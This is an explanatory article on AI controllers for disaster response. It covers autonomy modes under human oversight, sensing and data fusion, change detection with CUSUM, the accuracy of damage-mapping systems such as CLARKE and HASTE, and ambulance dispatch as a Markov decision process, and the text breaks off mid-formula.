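# AI controllers in disaster response: noticing change, reallocating rescue resources, and staying reliable under human oversight

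## What does an AI controller do in a disaster, and how much of it is automatic today?

An AI controller for disaster response is software that repeatedly takes in observations of a flood, fire or earthquake and recommends where to send rescue teams, boats, ambulances and drones, or sends them itself. The observations can be river gauge readings, emergency calls, satellite pictures or the positions of fire engines. Some controllers use machine learning, deriving their rules from examples. Others use mathematical optimisation, and many combine the two.

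"AI for disasters" covers software that maps damage, software that suggests where to send a boat, and software that sends the boat. People often confuse these, and the difference matters most when the software is wrong. A commander has a chance to notice a mistake in a map before sending a crew, but if the software sends the boat, the crew is already on the water by the time the commander can notice.

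### Who moves the rescuers now

On an ordinary day, a dispatch centre takes an emergency call, judges how urgent it is and sends the nearest suitable vehicle. For incidents too large to handle this way, many countries use some version of the incident command system, which California fire agencies developed after the disastrous fire season of 1970. One incident commander has overall responsibility and oversees separate sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each supervisor directs only a handful of people, and the planning section writes a new plan for every operational period, often twelve hours. When there are too few local crews, neighbouring towns, states or countries lend theirs under mutual aid agreements, which usually settle in advance who pays. The borrowed crews may arrive hours or days later, with their own radios and software.

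An AI controller joins an organisation that already has a way of doing allocation (assigning scarce resources to places or tasks) and reallocation (changing the assignment later). A disaster strains that organisation partly because calls outnumber the resources available. A dispatcher with ten ambulances and three calls only has to choose which vehicles to send, whereas a commander with three boats and forty calls has to decide which people will wait.

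Infrastructure also fails just when everyone needs it. Communication links, current data about the situation, access to the area, and safe transport in and out suffer most, according to *RESITEK*, a project description from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). After the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley, the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE started a project called lokik to give responders an independent network and a local picture of events in the acute phase. Some of the institute's employees had lived through the flood, and the chaos of the first hours and days motivated them.

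Extreme events are rare, so AI models have few past examples to learn from. An ambulance service can fit a model to years of data from ordinary days, but nobody has years of data on a valley's worst flood. Falconer (2026) reported in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has warned that this shortage of data can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires.

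### The control loop, in one flood

Suppose a river floods a small town that has three rescue boats. The controller begins with sensing. A gauge at the bridge reads 2.1 metres at one o'clock and 2.4 metres at two, callers report families stuck upstairs in two streets, and each boat's tracker sends its position.

In the estimating step, the controller uses those readings to work out what is happening and what will happen next. The river is rising 30 centimetres an hour. Twelve people who cannot climb stairs live in a care home whose floor is level with the gauge's 2.9-metre mark. At that rate, water will enter the home in about 100 minutes.

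The next step is to decide how many boats to send. A boat carries four residents and takes 25 minutes each way, including loading. One boat would need three trips, and the last four people would leave the building after 125 minutes, which is too late. With two boats, they would leave after 75 minutes. The controller therefore proposes moving a second boat from a street where the families are frightened but safe on their upper floors.

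Acting means radioing the order and sending out the boats. Checking means comparing what happens with what the plan assumed. Here, a crew reports a fallen tree, and the detour lengthens each leg to 40 minutes. Two boats would now get the last residents out after 120 minutes. The loop starts again, and the third boat has to join them, which leaves both streets without a boat.

A competent commander can work this out without a computer. Software becomes useful when there are sixty boats and four hundred calls, and the report about the tree is one of thirty from the last five minutes.

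Every step after the first depends on context awareness, the controller's up-to-date estimate of the hazard, the people in need, the access routes and its own resources. The usual breakdown is the three levels of situation awareness set out in 1995 by Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots keep track of what is going on. The first level is perceiving the relevant facts (the gauge reads 2.4 metres). The second is understanding what they mean together (the water is half a metre below the care home's floor). The third is projecting what will happen soon (water will be in the bedrooms by twenty to four). Each level depends on the one before it, so a missing fact undermines the forecast however good the forecasting model is. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that a model might lack the information that residents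 at the end of a road have no vehicles and need help to evacuate. It could predict the fire's path perfectly and still send the help elsewhere.

### Reliability, robustness, resilience

Engineers use these words for different properties, and sales material tends to blur them.

Reliability is the probability that something works as specified for a given time under given conditions. If the town's server fails at random once per 1,000 hours on average, its chance of getting through a 72-hour flood without failing is e^(−72/1000), or about 93%. The conditions matter because a failure rate measured in a dry, cooled server room gives little information about the same machine in a flooding basement.

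Robustness means performing acceptably under disturbances that the designers foresaw. The designers of the town's software know that gauges sometimes stick, so they have it compare the bridge gauge with one upstream and discount whichever has stopped moving. When a gauge sticks, the boats still go to roughly the right places.

Resilience is a system's ability to keep working at a reduced level, adapt and recover when something happens that nobody foresaw. For example, a landslide might take out the server, the phone mast and the road to the command post together. If each crew still has a map and the last list of calls on a tablet, and can keep working its own street until a link returns, the response continues, though less well than before. A system can be very reliable but not very resilient, or the reverse. The server with 93% reliability has no resilience if the crews can do nothing without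 it.

### From advice to automatic

How much a controller does by itself is separate from how well it works. In advice mode, it may show the rising water or suggest sending a boat, but a person has to give the order. In approval mode, it prepares the order and acts only after a person agrees. In veto mode, it acts unless someone objects in time, so silence counts as consent, even if the commander is silent because they are busy on another radio channel. In automatic mode, it acts without waiting for anyone to approve or object.

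A mode describes an action more than a product. The same system could launch a camera drone automatically, wait for approval before dropping water, and only advise on where firefighters should go. This is sensible because a needless drone flight only drains a battery, while moving a crew needlessly can lead to a death elsewhere. Readers therefore learn very little from a label such as "autonomous wildfire system" unless they know which actions it covers.

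### What exists in 2026

Software that informs is the oldest and most widespread kind. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Next-Generation Incident Command System, which is free to emergency agencies, gives responders a shared map, and people make all the decisions. Gaines (2025) recounts in *A software platform streamlines emergency response* that responders used it during a 2010 wildfire near the Californian towns of Campo and Potrero to share the fire's size, its rate of spread and the locations of their units. Bosnia and Herzegovina's security ministry was using it during wildfires in 2021. Damage-mapping systems such as CLARKE and HASTE also belong on this level, as does RegioGuard-PRO, a civil protection dashboard for public agencies and local governments that Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) describes as still under development.

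Some tools go further and predict the effects of possible actions. The fire authority of Orange County, California, is to test software that lets commanders choose an action, such as cutting a containment line, and model how it would change a fire's spread, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. FD to test software simulating wildfire response* (2026). Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues are developing a method that recommends the action itself, as Falconer describes. It predicts, two weeks ahead, how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression. A mathematical model then recommends a full allocation of crews among the fires, though only as advice. Fallon thought such research could help with decisions but added, "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

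The most complete example of a controller is mITRAR, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology redirected to wildfires after the Eaton Fire devastated Altadena in January 2025. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes every step of the loop. For sensing, the team is developing palm-sized devices that measure temperature, humidity, wind, gases and particles and detect flames at three wavelengths of light. The system also takes in the positions and water levels of fire engines. For estimating, it computes local wind and fire spread with fluid-dynamics models, because the usual satellite weather data are accurate only down to about 300 metres above the ground, and below that height hills and canyons bend the wind. For deciding, the software generates several possible responses, and new ones when the wind shifts. A fire chief can ask why it proposed an option and learn, for example,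 that two engines are low on water and no helicopter is free.

Each agency can also enter its own protocols and teach the system its preferences by showing how the agency would respond to simulated incidents. This is practical, but preferences learned from simulated fires are less reliable if the simulations are inaccurate.

Caltech's *Technology Platform* promises clear options "without replacing the fire commander's judgment", so the choice stays with the chief. This is advice mode for human crews but closer to approval for drones, as a demonstration at San Bernardino airport on 21 May 2026 showed. A sensor picked up smoke from a few metres away, a scout drone flew out to look, mITRAR offered several responses, and the person in charge picked a heavy-lift drone, which released its load of water on the target. The drone carries 15 kilograms, so the load was at most about 15 litres. Caltech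 calls the event a controlled demonstration, held largely to collect firefighters' opinions. It is evidence that the parts work together under favourable conditions, but it could not show whether mITRAR improves decisions in a real fire.

The developers also put the software on the devices in the field so that they can work independently if the 5G network goes down, and the system switches to whatever radio bands remain. By the definitions above, switching bands is an example of robustness, because the designers expected the network to fail. It would be resilience if the devices kept working alone after a failure that nobody had anticipated.

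Lokab, a German project, takes a different approach, using reinforcement learning. Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (1 December 2026) says the project aims to plan and coordinate logistics when infrastructure is severely impaired. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions many times, usually in a simulation, and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. This produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, such as which depot should supply which shelter once a bridge is out. Fraunhofer speaks of "automated response strategies", and Lokab perhaps aims for more automation than the other systems described here. But it is still at the research stage, and it is undecided whether a planner would treat the policy's output as a suggestion or a dispatch system would carry it out directly.

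### Looking for the exceptions

In these examples, the tools in use mostly provide information, the newer ones recommend actions, and people allocate resources. Officials describe the same division. Fallon told Falconer that AI is already used for monitoring, detection and data transfer in American wildfire management, while fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". Dispatch centres are also cautious. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls, none of which involves dispatching ambulances. The 42% includes centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share using it daily is smaller.

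Some ambulance dispatch systems are exceptions. Dispatch software commonly proposes the nearest suitable vehicle, and a service can configure some systems to send it without waiting for the dispatcher. London's ambulance service attempted automatic allocation as early as 1992. Everyday dispatch suits automation better than disaster response does because one call needs one vehicle, the roads are open, and the same situation recurs thousands of times a year.

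Launching a scout drone after an alarm, a cheap and easily reversed action, is the other candidate for automatic mode. Mory Gharib, who leads the mITRAR project, wants a network of sensors along the edge of built-up areas. Any alert would send a drone from a nearby agency to rule out a false alarm and find the fire's exact position. Caltech presents the network as a plan. At San Bernardino a scout drone did fly after a sensor alert, and the account of the day doesn't mention anyone approving the launch, but the demonstration involved only one drone and one staged cloud of smoke.

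*Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that American federal agencies already use drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite deliberate burns, while robots for rough terrain are still in testing. The buggy at San Bernardino drove itself down a steep slope and picked up a "passenger", but a person may still have chosen where it went. XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition for systems that detect and put out fires on their own, encourages machines that both choose where to go and get there themselves. The nearest thing to routine automatic action in a disaster is probably protective. The San Francisco Bay Area's BART railway, for example, slows its trains on an earthquake alert without waiting for a person, a response that doesn't involve deciding who gets limited help.

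Some developers do want to replace expert judgment, at least where no expert is available. Thomas Grübler, a co-founder of the wildfire-monitoring company OroraTech, told the aviation magazine Vertical that many experts in effect run a fire-spread forecast in their heads, and that as fires become more common, fires will reach organisations without such people. This is a fair point, and it makes the modes harder to separate. Advice mode assumes that someone can judge the advice and reject it, so in a fire department with no wildfire specialist, a recommendation works much like an order.

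### What emergency managers say is in the way

A RAND study counted 1,179 AI-enabled products for sale from 717 companies across 45 emergency management tasks, as reported in *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) by AIDE, a Markle Foundation initiative. But according to the RAND study itself, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), buyers choose among these products with limited time, limited technical capacity and little standardised information about how the products perform in real work.

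Fragmented data are a recurring problem. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that organisations "often operate in silos", so nobody has a complete picture of an incident. For a controller, this weakens perception, the lowest of Endsley's levels. Many of the products do little to help. According to HSToday's *Report Examines AI Adoption Pathways for Emergency Management*, a summary of the RAND findings, many do not support coordination across organisations, about one in five cannot run without another product, and many need internet connectivity, which a disaster may well cut off.

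Sometimes the data are not digital at all, and allocation software cannot send a pump that is listed only on paper. According to Fraunhofer IML's *Digital Helpers in Times of Need*, a Berlin fire department survey of German emergency and security organisations found that only about a third had digital inventory systems and about a tenth used them for ordering.

New technology is slow and expensive to buy. Daftari reported that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management system would cost $16 million to $25 million and take two to three years, and that it moved the system to an existing commercial cloud service instead. Smaller agencies face greater difficulties. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes pervasive staffing problems, shrinking funds and extremely costly commercial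 products. According to StateScoop, a news site that covers state government IT, three reports that the Markle Foundation's initiative produced with RAND and the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital identify governance, procurement and workforce skills as the biggest hurdle, rather than a lack of technology.

Flynn-Nevins also objected that agencies buy tools based on vendor demonstrations, which tend to use controlled scenarios and clean data that aren't available in a real emergency.

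## How does the system notice that the situation has changed?

In an emergency, observations arrive late and from many places, and they often contradict each other. A controller has to combine them into one estimate of what is happening, then decide whether a difference from the previous estimate reflects a real change or noise.

### Where the observations come from

| Source | Usual delay | Typical errors |
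|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Minutes, once someone notices and gets through | Vague locations, many calls about one incident, severity that is hard to judge by phone |
| River gauges | Minutes to an hour between transmissions | Drift, debris, a stuck sensor, a gauge that the flood washes away |
| Fixed cameras | Seconds to minutes | Fog or dust that looks like smoke, darkness, a blocked view |
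| Drones | An hour to a day, mostly spent moving the pictures | Shadows, small coverage, pictures that do not line up with the map |
| Satellites | Hours to days | Cloud, coarse detail, damage that does not show from above |
| Crowd reports from apps and social media | Minutes | Duplicates, rumours, wrong places, and sometimes deliberate falsehoods |

These delays vary with the hazard. Earthquakes can be detected very quickly because the motion sensors in Android phones pick up the first, weaker waves. According to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), Google's software then estimates the epicentre and magnitude within seconds, and can send alerts before the destructive waves arrive. Google is also helping to build FireSat, a group of satellites meant to detect a fire five metres across and recheck each area every 20 minutes. Its river model forecasts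 floods up to seven days ahead, even where there are no gauges. These are Google's figures for its own products, and seven days is the best case for the flood forecasts. With such a forecast, a commander can move boats to the right district in advance, but still needs gauges and callers to learn which streets are under water.

Drones, by contrast, are slow because they often collect more data than the surviving networks can carry, so someone drives the hard disks to the command post. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that drone teams at recent disasters brought back between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day.

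### Making one estimate out of several

Data fusion means combining several observations into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. The simplest method is a weighted average. Suppose the bridge gauge in the flooded town reads 2.40 metres, with a typical error of about 5 centimetres, and software that reads the waterline from a camera picture gives 2.60 metres, with a typical error of about 20 centimetres. Each reading gets a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error, so the gauge's weight is 1/0.05² = 400 and the camera's is 1/0.20² = 25. The fused estimate is (400 × 2.40 + 25 × 2.60) / 425, or about 2.41 metres, and its typical error is 1/√425, or just under 5 centimetres. The camera reading hardly changes the estimate because its typical error is four times as large as the gauge's.

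Readings also go out of date. If the river is rising 30 centimetres an hour, a picture from three hours ago shows water almost a metre lower than it is now. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for this, uses a model of how the river behaves to project the last estimate forward, and widens the uncertainty as time passes. When a new reading arrives, it corrects the estimate using the same kind of weights as above.

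All this assumes that the errors are independent and that their sizes are known. If debris jams the gauge at 2.40 metres while the river is really at 2.60, the fused estimate is 19 centimetres too low, even though its calculated error is only 5 centimetres. Good fusion software therefore first checks whether the sources differ by more than their errors can explain. A gap of 20 centimetres between this gauge and this camera is unremarkable, but if the camera showed 3.00 metres, the gap would be almost three times the typical combined error, and the software should alert someone instead of averaging the readings.

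Combining different kinds of data is harder. A person can combine what they see in a satellite picture and a drone picture of the same house, but AI systems have difficulty doing this, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. One approach is to convert all the data into the same kind of estimate before combining it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran such a system, RAPIDA, after the earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026. UNDP's *The power of data* explains that RAPIDA combines satellite pictures, AI damage detection, models of how hard the ground shook, and records of what stood where.

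### A running sum of evidence

Even with a good estimate, the controller needs a rule for deciding when something has changed. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose the town normally gets 4 emergency calls an hour, and would get 12 an hour after a levee breach. The software counts calls in ten-minute intervals, so it expects 0.67 calls per interval on an ordinary day and 2 after a breach. If calls arrive independently (a Poisson process), then a count of *k* calls adds

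*k* × ln(12/4) − (2 − 0.67) = 1.10*k* − 1.33

to the sum. This is the logarithm of how much likelier that count is after a breach than on an ordinary day. Two or more calls push the sum up, and one or none pull it down. The sum never falls below zero, because otherwise a quiet night would build up a large negative total that the calls after a breach would first have to cancel.

| Interval | Calls | Added | Sum |
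|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.96 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.86 | 3.69 |

The table uses unrounded weights. If the levee breaks at the start of the third interval and the threshold is 3, the alarm comes at the end of the fifth, 30 minutes after the breach. None of these counts would be alarming alone, because even on ordinary days three or more calls arrive in a ten-minute interval about once every five and a half hours.

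A lower threshold triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm in this example would come 10 minutes earlier, but ordinary calls would set it off about every four hours. With a threshold of 3, false alarms come about every 20 hours and the average delay after a real breach is about 40 minutes, so the alarm in the example came slightly sooner than average. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false alarms to roughly one every six days and lengthens the average delay to about 65 minutes. Each extra point on the threshold adds about 12 minutes of delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by almost three.

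The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm every four hours may be tolerable if it only launches a camera drone, but not if it pulls a boat away from another street. Drone swarms need the same kind of threshold for how certain a sighting must be before the swarm reacts.

This detector can also miss a smaller breach for hours. Such a breach might raise calls to only six an hour, or one per interval, and an interval with one call *lowers* the sum by 0.23. Running several sums side by side, each tuned to a different size of change, makes a miss less likely but adds false alarms. The normal rate also has to follow the time of day, or busy Friday evenings will set off flood alarms.

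Another way to shorten the delay is to use a source that reacts sooner than emergency calls. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) describes CROME, a system their group at Vanderbilt University built to detect road accidents from reports that drivers post in the navigation app Waze. Raising an alert for every Waze report would catch many accidents early, but would also send ambulances to many places where nothing had happened. CROME instead feeds the reports into a neural network along with traffic, weather and past accidents. The developers tune the network for both how many accidents it detects and how closely it places them in space and time (within a kilometre, for example), looking for settings where neither can improve without the other getting worse.

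In a test with data from Nashville, CROME detected more than 40% of incidents earlier than the usual channels did. This is promising for everyday accidents, but it means little without a false-alarm rate, which the overview leaves out. It is also unclear how well the method would work in a disaster, when people may have stopped driving or lost their mobile signal.

### When no news is bad news

In the CUSUM above, every interval without a call pulls the sum towards zero, so silence counts as a sign that all is well. In a disaster, this can be dangerously wrong, because the flood that traps people can also knock out the phone mast.

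Bayes' rule shows how quickly silence becomes suspicious. Say there is a 5% chance, before looking at the calls, that the network is down, and that a working network would bring 4 calls an hour. The chance of a working network bringing no calls for 30 minutes is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. A dead network brings no calls for certain. The probability that the network is down is therefore

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.135) ≈ 28%.

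A working network has an e^(−4), or 1.8%, chance of staying silent for 60 minutes, and after that much silence the probability that the network is down reaches about 74%. If the gauges already show a breach and the expected rate is 12 calls an hour, 30 minutes of silence raise that probability above 95%.

A missing reading is therefore evidence, and software loses that evidence if it fills the gap with a zero or the last known value. The calculation above compares only two explanations, but people might also have evacuated or be asleep, and some communities call for help less often than others even when the phones work. If an area is suspiciously silent, a sensible controller would check the mast or send a drone to look before moving any boats.

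The loss of signals other than calls can also be informative. After the Venezuelan earthquakes, satellites recorded less light at night over parts of Caracas, La Guaira and two other states, which UNDP took as a sign of possible power cuts.

To interpret silence, the software needs to know how many calls to expect from each place. A new tool from North Carolina State University could help, although its developers built it to show rescue crews arriving from all over the country where to start. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes a model that predicts which neighbourhoods will most need rescuers in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane. It uses census data to find areas where people would have trouble leaving beforehand, for example because of disability or poverty, and flood insurance data to find areas likely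 to flood. It makes predictions for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people.

The ranking uses data from before the storm, so it can't show by itself that the situation has changed. But an hour without calls is much more worrying from a tract near the top of the list than from one near the bottom.

### Reading damage from the air

Damage maps are the most developed part of this field. Texas A&M University's CLARKE assesses building damage from drone pictures. Mapping software stitches the pictures into one image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude, and CLARKE lays existing building outlines over it. A neural network gives each pixel a damage class, and CLARKE combines the classes inside each outline into one label for the building, from no damage to destroyed. The developers used pictures from ten disasters, in which 130 people had labelled 21,716 buildings.

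Researchers score such a system on recall (the share of damaged buildings that it finds) and precision (the share of its damage reports that are correct). The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. When Manzini and colleagues tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data, it got a macro F1 of 0.554. A macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each damage class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Random guessing would get 0.175, so the model did much better than chance but still made many mistakes.

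Florida used CLARKE after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures took about a day to reach the computer. The researchers inspected every result before passing it on. At Dekle Beach, the field crew shrank the pictures to send them over a weak connection, and the researchers judged the results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the full-size pictures, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label. Correcting misaligned building outlines changed 39.1% of the labels.

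*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test, an exercise in Florida and Missouri on 19 May 2026. CLARKE took 3.5 minutes on average to analyse an area, but uploading the pictures took around an hour, even though the phone network was intact. The researchers therefore want to run the software on computers that travel with the drone crews.

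CLARKE got a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings, and the researchers call this part of the system mature. Micro F1 is the same as accuracy here because it pools all the buildings. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building undamaged would have scored about 0.90. The exercise is reasonable evidence that the workflow runs smoothly and that the model can handle new terrain, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise damage, as the researchers acknowledge.

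CLARKE assessed roads poorly, marking 35% of their length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%. In one area it marked almost 80% as totally damaged. The main cause seems to have been that the road maps were slightly out of line with the pictures, so the software was judging the grass next to the road. Shadows and dark tarmac also caused errors. The researchers concluded that the road component was not ready for use. Six months later, Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) still presented route-finding around damaged roads as a benefit of the system, and reported that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on it.

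Emergency managers tend to tolerate such errors. Thomas Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that in tabletop exercises in Florida, they would accept 50% accuracy if the information came within a day. False alarms bothered them much less than missed damage. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that people responding to the two hurricanes immediately checked any road marked as damaged and largely ignored roads marked as clear.

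This tolerance for false alarms is acceptable when a person checks the map, but a routing program would send ambulances on long detours around passable roads that the map wrongly marks as blocked. Any controller that uses such a map needs the map's error rates as well as its labels.

### HASTE and the Venezuelan earthquakes

Microsoft's HASTE, which works mainly with satellite pictures, deals with unfamiliar disasters by training a small new model for every disaster. Juan Lavista Ferres of the company's AI for Good Lab told Fortune (2025) after the earthquake in Myanmar that one model can't work everywhere because "the Earth is too different, the natural disasters are too different."

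*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2026), Microsoft's report on its own system, describes two ways to find damaged buildings in images. In the first, an analyst draws shapes around a few damaged buildings, intact buildings and patches of background. A neural network learns from these examples, labels every pixel in the scene and gives each building a damage fraction, the share of its pixels that look damaged. One round takes an hour or two. In the second, an existing vision model turns each building into a list of numbers, the analyst clicks on a few examples, and a simple statistical classifier scores all the other buildings within seconds. With only a few dozen labelled buildings per disaster, the best versions of the second method ranked a damaged building above an intact one 84% of the time on a benchmark of past disasters.

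Two days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, Microsoft had mapped more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar, according to Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026). The complete assessment used the first method on five satellite scenes and covered about 72,000 buildings. Cloud hid 3,000 of them, and HASTE flagged 8,400, or 12% of the rest. Where overlapping scenes gave different results, the map marked the conflict for someone to review. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), drawing on a Microsoft article, reports that Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to decide which areas to help first.

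Robinson and colleagues give no accuracy figure for Venezuela, and results from other disasters vary widely. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, HASTE found 96% of the damaged buildings in Black River, and 82% of the buildings it flagged there were damaged. In Montego Bay, its recall was 86% and its precision 71%. Those figures exclude buildings under cloud, which were 65,000 of the 110,000 in Black River. They also come from comparing the map with an expert's reading of the imagery, so a house with an intact roof but a wrecked interior counts as undamaged in both.

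Checks on the ground are rarer. After a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, they showed 80% recall and 86% precision. Results were much worse after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared the lab's map with the real condition of health facilities. The map correctly marked 94% of the undamaged facilities as undamaged but found only 43% of the damaged ones. One reason is that the software doesn't count rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building.

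If the Venezuelan map had the Turkish error rates, the 8,400 flagged buildings would include about 3,400 undamaged ones, and the map would have missed about 6,600 damaged ones. Nobody has shown that those rates apply in Venezuela, and clinics may differ from houses, but the example shows how a total can look plausible while many individual labels are wrong. Such a map is useful for choosing neighbourhoods to search but a poor basis for ruling out individual addresses.

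Combining maps can help. The open dataset *2026 Venezuela earthquake* merges up to three AI sources, including Microsoft's map and one made from satellite radar, which works through cloud. Confidence is higher where more sources agree, and volunteers check the results.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of the clinics in a district are damaged and a map has the Turkish error rates. If the map flags a clinic, the probability that it is damaged rises from 10% to 44%. If a second map with the same error rates and independent errors also flags it, the probability rises to 85%. But two models that use the same hazy image and outdated building outlines will often be wrong about the same clinic, so the second flag raises the probability very little.

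People can judge damage to the same building differently from drone and satellite pictures. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared human damage labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% compared with the drone labels. Drone pictures are much sharper, but the researchers had no ground inspections to settle which label was right. A model trained on either kind of label will also learn its errors.

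Errors can also cause harm outside rescue work. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone pictures instead of inspections on the ground. Some labels were wrong, and repairable houses were demolished.

### Better forecasts, slower ambulances

Some controllers also forecast where the next incidents will happen, so that ambulances can wait nearby. The Vanderbilt group found that more accurate forecasts don't always bring help sooner.

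Pettet and colleagues studied three years of accidents on Tennessee's interstate highways. When they divided the roads into segments and the days into four-hour windows, more than 99% of the combinations had no accident, so a model that always predicted "no accident" would be over 99% accurate but useless for placing ambulances. To deal with this, the researchers grouped similar segments and rebalanced the data before training several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. They then connected each model to software that positions ambulances and measured response times to simulated incidents. The forecasts cut response times compared with current practice, but the models with the best scores on standard measures such as F1 cut them by less than some models with worse scores.

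A likely explanation is that F1 treats all misses alike, but for an ambulance it matters how far off the forecast was. For example, two models might each predict the locations of ten accidents. The first gets the exact kilometre six times but is 40 kilometres off the other four times, while the second is always 2 kilometres off. The first model's F1 score is 0.6 and the second's is 0. But an ambulance waiting at the predicted location would be 16 kilometres from the accident on average with the first model, and 2 kilometres with the second.

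First responders told the researchers they wanted to know which stretches of road were riskier than others, which a yes-or-no prediction for each stretch does not show. The researchers therefore also measure how well each forecast matches the actual distribution of accidents across the map, and they evaluate the forecasting and the ambulance placement together.

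## How does it decide which rescuers to move?

Always sending the nearest free vehicle can make callers wait longer overall, as an example with two ambulances shows. Ambulance 1 is 4 minutes from X and 5 minutes from Y. Ambulance 2 is 6 minutes from X and 15 from Y. Someone at X calls first, so nearest-first dispatch sends ambulance 1, which arrives in 4 minutes. Then someone at Y calls. Only ambulance 2 is free, and it takes 15 minutes, so the two callers wait 19 minutes in total. If ambulance 2 had gone to X and ambulance 1 to Y, they would have waited 6 and 5 minutes, or 11 in total.

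The better plan makes X wait two minutes longer so that Y can wait ten minutes less. But when X calls, nobody knows whether Y will call too. If *p* is the probability that Y calls while the first ambulance is busy, the expected total wait is 4 + 15*p* minutes if ambulance 1 goes to X, and 6 + 5*p* minutes if ambulance 2 goes. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2. On a quiet night *p* is probably far lower, and nearest-first is the better rule. In a flood *p* may be close to 1, or both calls may already be waiting, and then sending ambulance 2 to X gives the shorter total wait.

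### Why agencies keep sending the nearest vehicle

The caller at X might be in cardiac arrest, when two minutes matter a great deal. Dispatchers find it very hard to judge severity from a call, and emergency agencies told Pettet and colleagues that legal constraints also require them to send the nearest responder. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) describes the constraint as moral. A dispatcher who holds back the nearest ambulance makes a known patient wait for the sake of someone who may never call, which is hard to defend if the patient dies.

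"Nearest" can be a crude measure. *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nashville's dispatch system used straight-line distance, which ignores roads and traffic. By that measure, the closest ambulance might be on a motorway, heading the wrong way with nowhere to turn. An agency can keep the nearest-first rule and fix this by estimating travel times properly.

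Many researchers keep the dispatch rule unchanged and optimise where vehicles wait between calls. In the example, ambulance 1 still goes to X, but ambulance 2 immediately starts driving towards Y. If ambulance 2 is within 7 minutes of Y when the second call comes, the total wait is again 11 minutes, without holding an ambulance back from X.

### The choice as a Markov decision process

The standard way to state the problem is as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact version for ambulances:

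- The state is the location of the current call and a list of which ambulances are busy.
- An action sends one of the free ambulances.
- The transition probabilities describe what happens next. Either a new call arrives or a busy ambulance finishes its job, and the chance of each event is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.
- The reward is negative here, a cost equal to the response time.
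- The objective is to find the policy with the lowest average response time in the long run.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects the future. For each call at place *j*, the best policy picks the free ambulance *a* that minimises

*t*(*a*, *j*) + *J*(ambulances left after sending *a*),

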